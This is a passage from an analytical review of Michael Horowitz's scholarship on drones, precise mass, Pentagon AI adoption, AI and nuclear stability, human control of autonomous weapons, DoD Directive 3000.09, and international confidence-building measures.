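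Calcara and his co-authors mostly studied larger drones that cost millions of dollars and that air forces do not want to lose. Horowitz and Kahn agree that those are suited to use against opponents without sophisticated air defences. A force using precise mass expects to lose most of its drones, so showing that defenders can shoot them down does not refute the idea. Biddle's objection is harder to answer. He wrote before drones became the deadliest weapon at the front, and Scharre reports that they now cause most Russian casualties, as artillery once did. But drones have also made it hard for either army to gather forces for an attack, which looks more like the trench deadlock Biddle described than a new way of winning.

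Horowitz's more careful statements are harder to dispute. He and Schwartz write that cheap systems will complement existing ones and that combined-arms warfare remains key to success. Boot writes in *The Iran War's Hard Lessons* that the Pentagon's most obvious strength in Iran was its use of precision weapons from the air at little risk to its own troops. The US Navy fired several years' worth of Tomahawk cruise missiles in that war. Both wars support the claim that precise mass gives weaker states options they previously lacked, but they offer much less support for the claim that it decides who wins.

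### The Pentagon's own pace

Horowitz's adoption theory predicts that a rich military with decades of success will be slow to reorganise around cheap weapons. The US Department of Defense launched the Replicator initiative in 2023, while Horowitz worked there, to field thousands of low-cost autonomous systems quickly. He and Schwartz called it "an excellent start" in December 2024. Scharre reports that it yielded only hundreds of systems. Horowitz and Kahn put spending on fielding precise mass at less than 0.5% of the US defence budget.

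Horowitz blames the organisation, and in *The Navy Needs Precise Mass and Here Is How to Get There* (Horowitz, 2026) he gives the example of a large robotic ship that the Navy insisted sailors should also be able to live on. Beds, kitchens and air conditioning helped push the cost of the first one to $500 million. The *Defiant*, a smaller test vessel with no room for a crew, cost about $25 million before weapons and mission systems. It was still in sea trials when he wrote, and he accepts that such ships have yet to prove reliable under jamming and cyberattack.

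Organisation is only part of the explanation. Scharre points out that small drones grew out of a hobby market dominated by the Chinese company DJI. The Pentagon does not want to depend on China, its chief competitor, so it pays far more for American models. Ukraine was also fighting for its survival, which pushed it to move quickly.

The Pentagon has acquired at least one weapon quickly. American engineers copied the Shahed to make the LUCAS attack drone, which went through the acquisition process in 18 months and first saw combat in the opening strikes on Iran. According to TWZ's *How America's Shahed-136 Clone Became an Indispensible Weapon of War*, Horowitz pushed for the drone's creation as an official, so he is not a neutral judge of it.

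Horowitz's main complaint about AI software has been that successful trials do not spread. In *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?*, Plumb and Horowitz (2025) criticised the decision to move the Pentagon's chief AI office, which Radha Iyengar Plumb had run, from the senior leadership into the research branch. They feared that the services would take the move as a sign that AI was still an experiment, and that AI would return to the slow ordinary budget process. Their model of success was a command-and-control programme in which operators worked directly with engineers. It produced a basic working version in 18 months and was in use globally six months later.

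The number of Pentagon staff using commercial AI tools has since risen from 80,000 in December 2025 to 1.5 million in June 2026, according to figures that Fortune (2026) took from the department's chief technology officer. That is still fewer than half of its 3.5 million employees, and Fortune reports that nobody yet knows whether the work done with these tools is any good. The January 2026 AI strategy requires the department to adopt leading models within 30 days of release, but an article in War on the Rocks warns that without more investment in policy, workforce and infrastructure, use will stay confined to a few early-adopter offices. Access has therefore grown much faster than Plumb and Horowitz feared it would, but their question about whether the military would change how it works remains open. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the US Military*, by an Army aviation officer,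 predicts that physical autonomous systems will be harder to spread than software for intelligence and decision support.

### Checking the 2018 forecast

Horowitz suggested in 2018 that quantity might matter again in war. It now does, though AI was not the main reason. Most drones still have a remote pilot or follow simple programmed routes, according to Scharre. Many Ukrainian drones can steer themselves over the last few hundred metres if jamming cuts the link to the pilot, and some long-range ones navigate by comparing camera images with stored satellite pictures. The coordinated swarms that Horowitz thought would threaten the standing of fighter pilots have not yet appeared in large numbers, so the hardest test of his argument about organisation has not happened.

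Cheap drones did spread quickly. Iran's design went to Russia, the Houthis and then the United States. These drones are a rough example of the category in his grid for which the book had no case.

AI models have spread at a rate between Horowitz's two scenarios, in which commercial AI spreads quickly and military AI spreads slowly. Scharre says the leading Chinese models are only months behind the American ones, and cites an October 2025 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the best downloadable models trailed the leading models by about three months. One reason is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers at a fraction of the original cost. Distillation has greatly lowered the cost barrier that Horowitz thought might confine advanced AI to a few countries.

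Computing power still matters, both for training models and for running them. Running the most advanced models for a whole military takes a great deal of computing power, and Scharre compares a country's supply of it to manufacturing capacity in the industrial age. A small state can download a good model, but it cannot necessarily run thousands of copies to sort intelligence and plan strikes, as the United States did against Iran with the Maven Smart System, a descendant of Project Maven. US export controls on chips target the capacity to run models at scale. The two scenarios now describe different parts of the same technology, because the models spread quickly while the capacity to use them at scale spreads slowly.

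### Speed and the fear of losing fast

Recent wars provide some evidence about drones and AI but almost none about nuclear weapons, so Horowitz has to reason about those from theory and Cold War history. He based his 2019 article "When Speed Kills" on the ways autonomous weapons can operate faster and leave people less control over choices on the battlefield, according to GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*.

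Speed can help the faster side win sooner, but it also means a country can lose sooner. *NTI Seminar*, Sullivan's summary of a talk by Horowitz, reports his warning that fear of losing quickly could lead nuclear-armed leaders to automate their ability to strike first. A leader who expects a conventional defeat within hours, rather than days, has less time to wait and negotiate, and may put missiles on alert to launch at the first warning or authorise local commanders to fire them. Either step makes a mistake more dangerous and gives a rival who notices it a reason to speed up as well.

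In *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) distinguish two ways that reduced human control can lead to unwanted escalation. In accidental escalation, a state does something it didn't intend, as when a software fault makes a drone fire on a ship. In inadvertent escalation, the state acts deliberately but doesn't know that it is crossing a rival's red line. For example, sending an autonomous vessel to shadow a submarine could cause inadvertent escalation if the submarine carried the rival's nuclear deterrent.

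Horowitz and colleagues also argued that AI in conventional forces could matter as much as AI in nuclear forces. If it gave one side a large conventional advantage, the weaker side might rely more on its nuclear weapons. They expected the riskiest uses of autonomy to come from states that doubted their second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack.

### Three stages of trust

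In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) developed that expectation into a fuller theory. He acknowledges that it is "hard to make a strong empirical claim, or even a weak one". He uses "strategic stability" to mean a situation in which no nuclear-armed rival feels pressure to strike first. Whether AI weakens stability depends partly on the gap between how well a system works and how well people think it works.

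Horowitz divides the life of a technology into three stages. In the first, automation bias, people overrate the technology and stop looking for its errors. A military might then trust an unreliable warning system, or take chances in a crisis because it overestimates its surveillance. Disappointments then lead to a trust gap, in which people underrate the technology. Union generals in the American Civil War, for example, kept muzzle-loading rifles although better repeating rifles existed. In the nuclear case, a military at this stage could go without a tool that would have exposed a false alarm. With experience, people's trust comes to match how well the technology works, which Horowitz calls calibration.

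Horowitz calls the model notional and admits that some technologies, such as DVD players, skipped the hype. Accidents can also reverse adoption. A more serious difficulty is that the last stage, calibration, may be hard to reach in nuclear warning. Soldiers learned what repeating rifles could do by firing them, but nobody has a record of real nuclear attacks against which to test a warning algorithm. Operators could therefore gain years of experience without learning how it behaves in a real attack. Horowitz suggests that slight distrust of an effective system may be a useful hedge, and for early warning that seems a better aim than calibration.

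### Warning, tracking and uncrewed platforms

Horowitz gives arguments for and against danger in several areas, including early warning. His example there is from 1983, when a Soviet system reported an American missile attack and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a malfunction. A machine-learning system would have to train on simulated attacks, an enemy might deceive it, and an officer in Petrov's position might defer to it. On the other side, militaries test their systems and dislike giving up control, and the Pentagon promised in its 2022 nuclear policy to keep a human "in the loop". Faster detection could also give a leader more time to think.

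Submarines and mobile missile launchers are hard to find, which lets a state retaliate after a nuclear attack. Drones that watch launchers continuously, or sensors in the straits that submarines pass through, might make them easier to find. A government that feared losing these weapons would be under pressure to use them early. Horowitz doubts that tracking alone would be enough for a successful attack. An attacker would need to locate every launcher at once, send that information to its weapons and hit the launchers before they moved. Underwater drones have little power and communicate poorly, and covering the oceans would take an enormous number of sensors.

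Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues the opposite, that a large AI lead could let one power disarm another. Horowitz grants that the danger grows if AI and related technologies advance faster than most experts assume. To show how uncertain the pace is, he cites a 2017 survey in which the average researcher expected AI to do mathematical research in about 45 years, with answers ranging from about 15 to almost 85. Such wide disagreement should lower confidence in any argument that relies on slow progress, but his strongest points concern batteries, communications and travel time, which better software does not fix directly.

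The last dispute concerns uncrewed bombers and submarines that carry nuclear weapons. They could stay out for months and make a small arsenal harder to destroy, but nobody on board could correct an error, so Horowitz expects most states to reject them. He treats Russia as a major exception because of Poseidon, its reported nuclear-armed underwater drone.

### What would count against the theory

Horowitz concludes that the more confident a state is in its second-strike capability, the less likely it is to use AI in dangerous ways. North Korea and perhaps Pakistan should therefore be more tempted to do so than the United States. The clearest evidence against this conclusion would be if a state with a secure deterrent, such as the United States, removed people from warning or launch decisions while a more vulnerable state with the same technology kept them involved.

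Russia shows how easily the theory could avoid being disproved by such a test. It has a vast arsenal, yet it has pursued Poseidon. Horowitz explains this by Russia's conventional inferiority to the United States, which makes it rely more on nuclear weapons. That is plausible, but conventional inferiority is a different cause from doubt about a second strike. To test the theory, researchers would have to use alert levels or internal documents to measure a government's confidence in its second strike before it automates anything, rather than infer doubt from the automation. They would also have to separate the effect of that confidence from the effect of regime type, because Horowitz thinks autocrats may automate to avoid depending on officers they distrust.

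His own experiments suggest another motive for automation. In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) asked British members of parliament and two samples of the public about a future Russian invasion of Estonia, varying the threat Russia made to keep NATO out. In all three studies they found some evidence, though inconsistent, that a nuclear threat was more credible or effective when a machine would carry it out. A leader might back down because retaliation would be suicidal, and handing the decision to a computer makes backing down harder. The experiments measure how targets react, not what nuclear states choose to do. But if the effect is real, even a state with a secure second strike could gain from automation when it wants to coerce another state.

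States have so far been cautious in practice. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), Scharre and Michael Depp revisit their 2024 assessment and find that nuclear AI is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. Work continues on uses such as the cybersecurity of nuclear command systems, but most effort goes into planning, intelligence and office work. They also see modest progress in China's public agreement with the United States, in November 2024, that humans must control nuclear weapons. Horowitz's theory predicts American restraint because the United States has a secure deterrent. But a department with more urgent uses for AI would probably show the same restraint, so it does little to confirm his explanation. North Korea's choices would be more informative, but they are much harder to observe.

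## Rules for autonomous weapons: human judgment, the Pentagon directive and international measures

China and the United States agreed in 2024 that humans must control nuclear weapons, but governments have never agreed on what human control of a conventional weapon would involve. The campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, and supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons took it up at United Nations talks in Geneva the next year. In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, Horowitz and Scharre (2015) worried that the phrase would be an empty platitude without a definition, and tried to define it.

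### What human control would require

They borrow a thought experiment from the ban's supporters. Someone sits in a room and presses a button whenever a light comes on, and each press fires a weapon. A human has fired it, but has no control worth the name, because that person knows nothing about the target. Horowitz and Scharre compared this with the way soldiers, pilots and ships' crews use weapons now, and concluded that meaningful control has three elements:

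- Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
- They know enough about the target, the weapon and the situation to ensure that what they are doing is lawful.
- Designers have tested the weapon, and the military has trained its operators, so that they can control it effectively.

The elements address three ethical objections. The first is the "accountability gap". If a weapon malfunctions and hits the wrong target, there may be nobody responsible, since no person chose that target. The real-world example given is the Patriot accidents of 2003. The second is that weighing civilian deaths against military gain is a moral judgment, which people ought to make even if a machine could do it lawfully. The third is that a weapon that is legal when it works might still be unsafe, because one fault could make it attack many wrong targets.

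Horowitz and Scharre rejected stricter definitions. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics, wanted commanders to have full awareness of the target area and a way to call off the attack. Horowitz and Scharre replied that no one has had full awareness since at least the invention of the catapult, and that a thrown rock can't be called back either. They also pointed out that at least 30 countries had defensive systems that fire at incoming missiles without a person approving each shot.

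The comparison with rocks is not very convincing, because a rock cannot change targets after it is thrown. An autonomous weapon may search for an hour, and what its operator knew at launch becomes more outdated as it does. Article 36 proposed a better test, under which control stops being meaningful once a weapon carries out several attacks that each need a new judgment. Much of the dispute is over whether a person must control every attack or could exercise control at a higher level, for instance by setting the rules of engagement, and Horowitz and Scharre left this question open.

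The US standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". "Control" suggests that someone directs the weapon during the attack, whereas a commander can exercise judgment beforehand, when deciding whether to launch. "Appropriate" also lets the requirement vary. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, American diplomats told the UN in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level of judgment depends on where and how a force uses the weapon. The 2015 definition is closer to the American phrase than to the campaigners'. This is not very surprising, since Scharre had led the Pentagon working group that drafted the original US policy in 2012. He later annotated the revised version (Scharre 2023).

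### The case for a ban

Supporters of new law think the existing rules were written for human decisions and fit machines badly. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, points to a Ukrainian attack near Bakhmut two years earlier, in which ten drones using AI to identify targets killed at least two soldiers. Some supporters also think a machine should not kill a person, even in an attack that complies with every law of war, because such a killing violates human dignity.

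Horowitz and Scharre asked what problem would remain if an autonomous weapon could meet all existing legal requirements, without saying outright that none would. Horowitz has since answered that the law already binds the people who use these weapons, and that the right policy is to keep those people responsible and accountable. This deals with accountability if armies really do hold commanders to account, but it does little to answer someone who objects to the killing itself.

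Horowitz also replies that no one can ban autonomous weapons without defining them. In *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* (Council on Foreign Relations, October 2026), he and Kahn complain that people use the same words for anything from a cruise missile that flies without GPS to a Terminator that decides for itself whom to kill. They treat autonomy as a spectrum, measured by how much discretion a weapon has in selecting and engaging targets. Militaries have long been moving along that spectrum. The Patriot and the Navy's close-in guns, both fielded in the 1980s, can detect and fire at incoming threats faster than any person could.

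The argument works against a ban on "autonomous weapons" in general, but much less well against the narrower ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons proposed in *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), a post on the International Committee of the Red Cross's law blog. Whether the narrower ban covers a weapon depends on what the weapon attacks, so a government could define the ban without first deciding how much autonomy is too much. There would still be hard cases, such as a drone that attacks a truck with people inside, but treaties often have those.

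A UN expert group adopted a report by consensus on 4 September 2026 that characterises lethal autonomous weapons, though EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) has the phrase "Consensus Without Agreement?" in its title. In November, 98 states backed a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But the Geneva conference that month worked by consensus, and Russia rejected the word "negotiate". States agreed instead to "elaborate" an instrument whose content and legal status remain open, as Løvold (2026) reported in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Opposition from some powerful states, as well as a lack of definitions, was therefore holding up a treaty.

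### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Definitions also mattered in the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic in early 2026. Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of its model in lethal autonomous weapons and in domestic mass surveillance. Nguyen and Horowitz recount in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* that the Pentagon demanded the right to use the model for "all lawful purposes", designated the company a supply-chain risk and turned to other suppliers.

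Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, used "fully autonomous weapons" to mean weapons that take people out of the loop entirely. He said current models were too unreliable for them, but allowed that such weapons might one day be needed. The Pentagon's broader term, "autonomous weapon system", also covers a ship's gun that shoots down missiles while a sailor watches, ready to stop it. Horowitz and Kahn think this difference contributed to the rupture between Anthropic and the Pentagon. They add that it isn't yet clear what a large language model would contribute inside a weapon, since narrow software is easier to test and can run on the weapon itself.

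Even with a shared glossary, the two sides would have disagreed about whether a supplier may limit what the military lawfully does with its product. President Trump answered that question in June 2026 in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on, or materially modify it without the government's approval. It also directs them to end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy. Horowitz asked what the United States would gain by depriving itself of one of the world's leading AI companies.

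### What Directive 3000.09 covers

The Pentagon's definition comes from Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which replaced the 2012 version on 25 January 2023. The directive applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems, including armed platforms with a crew or a remote pilot. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The directive does not apply to cyber weapons, mines, unguided or manually guided munitions, unarmed platforms or systems that are not weapons.

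Most weapons with some autonomy never need approval from the department's most senior officials.

| Kind of weapon | Example | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous, with no autonomous mode | A missile that homes in on a ship the operator chose | No |
| Operator-supervised, defending a base or crewed platform against incoming objects | The Navy's close-in gun | No |
| Operator-supervised, defending a deployed uncrewed vehicle or vessel against objects | A similar gun on a robotic ship | No |
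| Autonomous, using non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects | A jammer that disables drones | No |
| Any other autonomous weapon | A drone that searches an area for tanks and attacks them | Yes, before development and again before fielding |

The exemptions for autonomous weapons cover only those that target objects, so any autonomous weapon meant to target people needs the review. US policy therefore already distinguishes between targeting people and targeting objects, as the ban proposed in the ICRC post would, but only to decide which weapons get extra scrutiny.

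The directive also excludes systems that are not weapons. Horowitz and Kahn distinguish between the decision to start an operation, the targeting process within it, and the use of a particular weapon. Decision-support systems such as Maven belong to the targeting process, so the directive does not treat them as weapons. This distinction does not address the problem raised in 2015. An officer who approves a list of recommended targets without time to check them is close to the person in the thought experiment who presses a button when the light comes on, and the experiments on automation bias suggest that this worry is justified.

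The 2023 revision was modest. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), the department's own announcement, says the core was unchanged and cites new technology, a reorganised department and a different security environment as reasons for the update. The new text added the exemption for defending uncrewed platforms and a requirement to follow the department's ethical principles for AI. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), it also set up a working group to advise on whether a weapon needs review, with members from offices including policy, testing, the Joint Staff and the general counsel.

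The Pentagon's policy office originated the directive, and Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks approved it. At the time, Horowitz directed the Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, part of the same organisation. When he defends the directive, he is defending the work of an organisation he belonged to, though he also knows better than most outsiders how the directive operates.

### One weapon through the review

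Suppose the Army wants a drone that flies to a ten-kilometre square, looks for tanks and attacks them without further human approval. The drone is semi-autonomous and does not need the senior review if an operator has picked out a particular formation of tanks, but it is autonomous if it may attack any enemy tank it finds in the square. Just Security describes a case in between, in which a swarm takes off twenty minutes after aerial scouts spot a formation, and the tanks have scattered by the time it arrives. It is unclear whether the swarm may find and attack them one by one and still count as semi-autonomous.

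If the drone may attack any tank, the under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it before formal development. The Army has to show them that the design allows appropriate human judgment, and that the drone will stay within the time and area its commander intended or else stop or request instructions. The drone also needs protection against tampering, a testing plan and a preliminary legal review.

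Engineers then build the drone and test it in realistic conditions against an opponent who adapts, and who might use decoys or park tractors where tanks would be expected. Before the Army can field the drone, three officials must review it again, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the research chief. They examine test results, controls, training and tactics, and a full legal review. The directive does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, so the officials can approve the drone if they are satisfied.

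The Army could not avoid the review by promising to use the drone cautiously. Anduril, an American defence company, markets its Altius drones as able to complete a mission under an operator's supervision, but its chief executive has said that the operator makes the final decision. The semi-autonomous exemption covers only weapons designed without an autonomous mode, so a drone with such a mode would need approval even if operators kept it switched off. Breaking Defense (2023) notes, however, that the deputy secretary can waive most of the review "in cases of urgent military need".

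### The revision ordered in 2026

The June memorandum gave the defense secretary 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update the directive, and ordered a review every year after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text remains the public statement of the policy.

Horowitz called the update common sense because officials already expected one, technology had advanced, and a document written for bureaucrats could use plainer language now that the public reads it. He saw more continuity than change in the memorandum overall, but doubted that people would trust this White House to keep its promises about accountability, and wanted Congress to keep watching. The Senate's draft defence bill contains dozens of pages on autonomous weapons and AI, which he and Kahn describe as micro-level regulation and blame partly on confusion about the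 terms. His two positions are somewhat in tension. If the executive's promises aren't enough, detailed law is the obvious alternative, and a legislature that distrusts the Pentagon will probably write more of it than he would like.

### Measures between rivals

Horowitz, Kahn and Casey Mahoney proposed in the journal *Orbis* in 2020 that states adopt confidence-building measures for military AI, meaning voluntary steps that lower the risk of accidental or mistaken war. These measures address risks that a national directive can't, such as a misunderstanding between two navies. Horowitz and Scharre developed the idea in a 2021 CNAS report.

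Sharing information is the easiest of these. A state can publish its policy on autonomous weapons, explain how it tests them, or give notice of an exercise. Openness about testing gives rivals less reason to assume the worst. It could also spread better testing practice, which would make accidents less likely. But governments will not reveal details that help an enemy fool the system, and without details rivals have little reason to believe a reassuring statement.

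Horowitz and Scharre suggested firmer limits for nuclear weapons. States would keep humans in control of any launch and forgo uncrewed vehicles that carry nuclear weapons. Both rules keep a person in a position to catch an error before it becomes irreversible. The vehicle rule would be somewhat easier to check, since a new class of submarine is hard to hide completely, while nobody outside a government can see whether its launch procedure requires a person's approval in practice.

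Their most original proposal was an incidents agreement for autonomous systems, modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972. American and Soviet ships had been harassing each other and sometimes colliding. The two navies agreed to keep clear of one another, signal their manoeuvres and refrain from mock attacks, and they met every year to review what had gone wrong. If an uncrewed boat swerved in front of a destroyer today, the destroyer's captain couldn't tell whether somebody had ordered the move, the software had failed or an attack was starting. Agreed rules would make such manoeuvres rarer, and a channel for complaints would give both sides an alternative to shooting, which matters more when machines leave less time to reconsider.

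The 1972 agreement needed no inspectors, because each captain could see what the other ship did. Under the new one, captains could still see what a ship did but not what caused it, so a state could harass its rival on purpose and blame a bug. A limit on autonomy itself would be even harder to verify, because it concerns software rather than hardware. Inspectors would have to read the code, which no military wants a rival to do, and the owner could change it the day after they left. This is a good reason to start with measures that are useful even without inspection, though such measures mainly restrain states that already want to avoid an accident.

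### The Political Declaration

The United States put part of this programme into the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which it announced in The Hague in February 2023 and reissued with its first endorsers that November. The State Department led the diplomacy, while Horowitz worked on the subject at the Pentagon. The declaration is not legally binding and contains no bans. States that endorse it say they will use military AI in line with international law, have senior officials oversee high-consequence applications, test systems throughout their life cycles, train personnel to guard against automation bias, and be able to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

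Roughly sixty states endorsed the declaration, many of them American allies, but China, Russia and India did not. The November text dropped the February clause calling for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The declaration therefore spread the norms on which American policy was already based, but it lacked the nuclear limit that Horowitz and Scharre had wanted and the endorsement of the rivals with whom a dangerous misunderstanding is most likely.

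Its current status is uncertain. The United States does not appear to have withdrawn, but the June 2026 memorandum, which sets out the administration's whole approach to AI in national security, doesn't mention it. The United States has also shown less interest in similar documents. At the third summit on responsible military AI, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a non-binding set of principles on subjects such as human responsibility, testing and training. Neither the United States nor China signed. The United States had endorsed the document from the previous summit, in Seoul in 2024, but China had not.

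### Whether the rules change anything

Governments can endorse the declaration without testing any weapon more carefully as a result, so the number of endorsers does not measure its effect. States that already follow a rule are the most likely to sign it, so a good record among signatories would prove little by itself. Evidence of an effect would be a military changing its procedures after endorsing the declaration, or reviewers sending a weapon back for redesign.

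Neither is easy to find for the directive. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through the senior review. When campaigners asked again in January 2023, an official would not discuss individual systems, according to Human Rights Watch (2023). Developers may have designed their weapons to stay below the threshold for review, which would be a real effect of the directive, or the threshold may have been set where few projects would reach it. Reviews may also have happened in secret since 2019.

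More weapons should reach the threshold soon. The Pentagon is building an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its scattered drone programmes together and field cheap uncrewed systems quickly. The command is meant to begin operating by 1 October 2027. A memo reported by Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, sets dates for new robotics career fields and for nominating a commander. If the command is in a hurry, the number of waivers it requests will be a better measure of the directive's effect than the revised wording.
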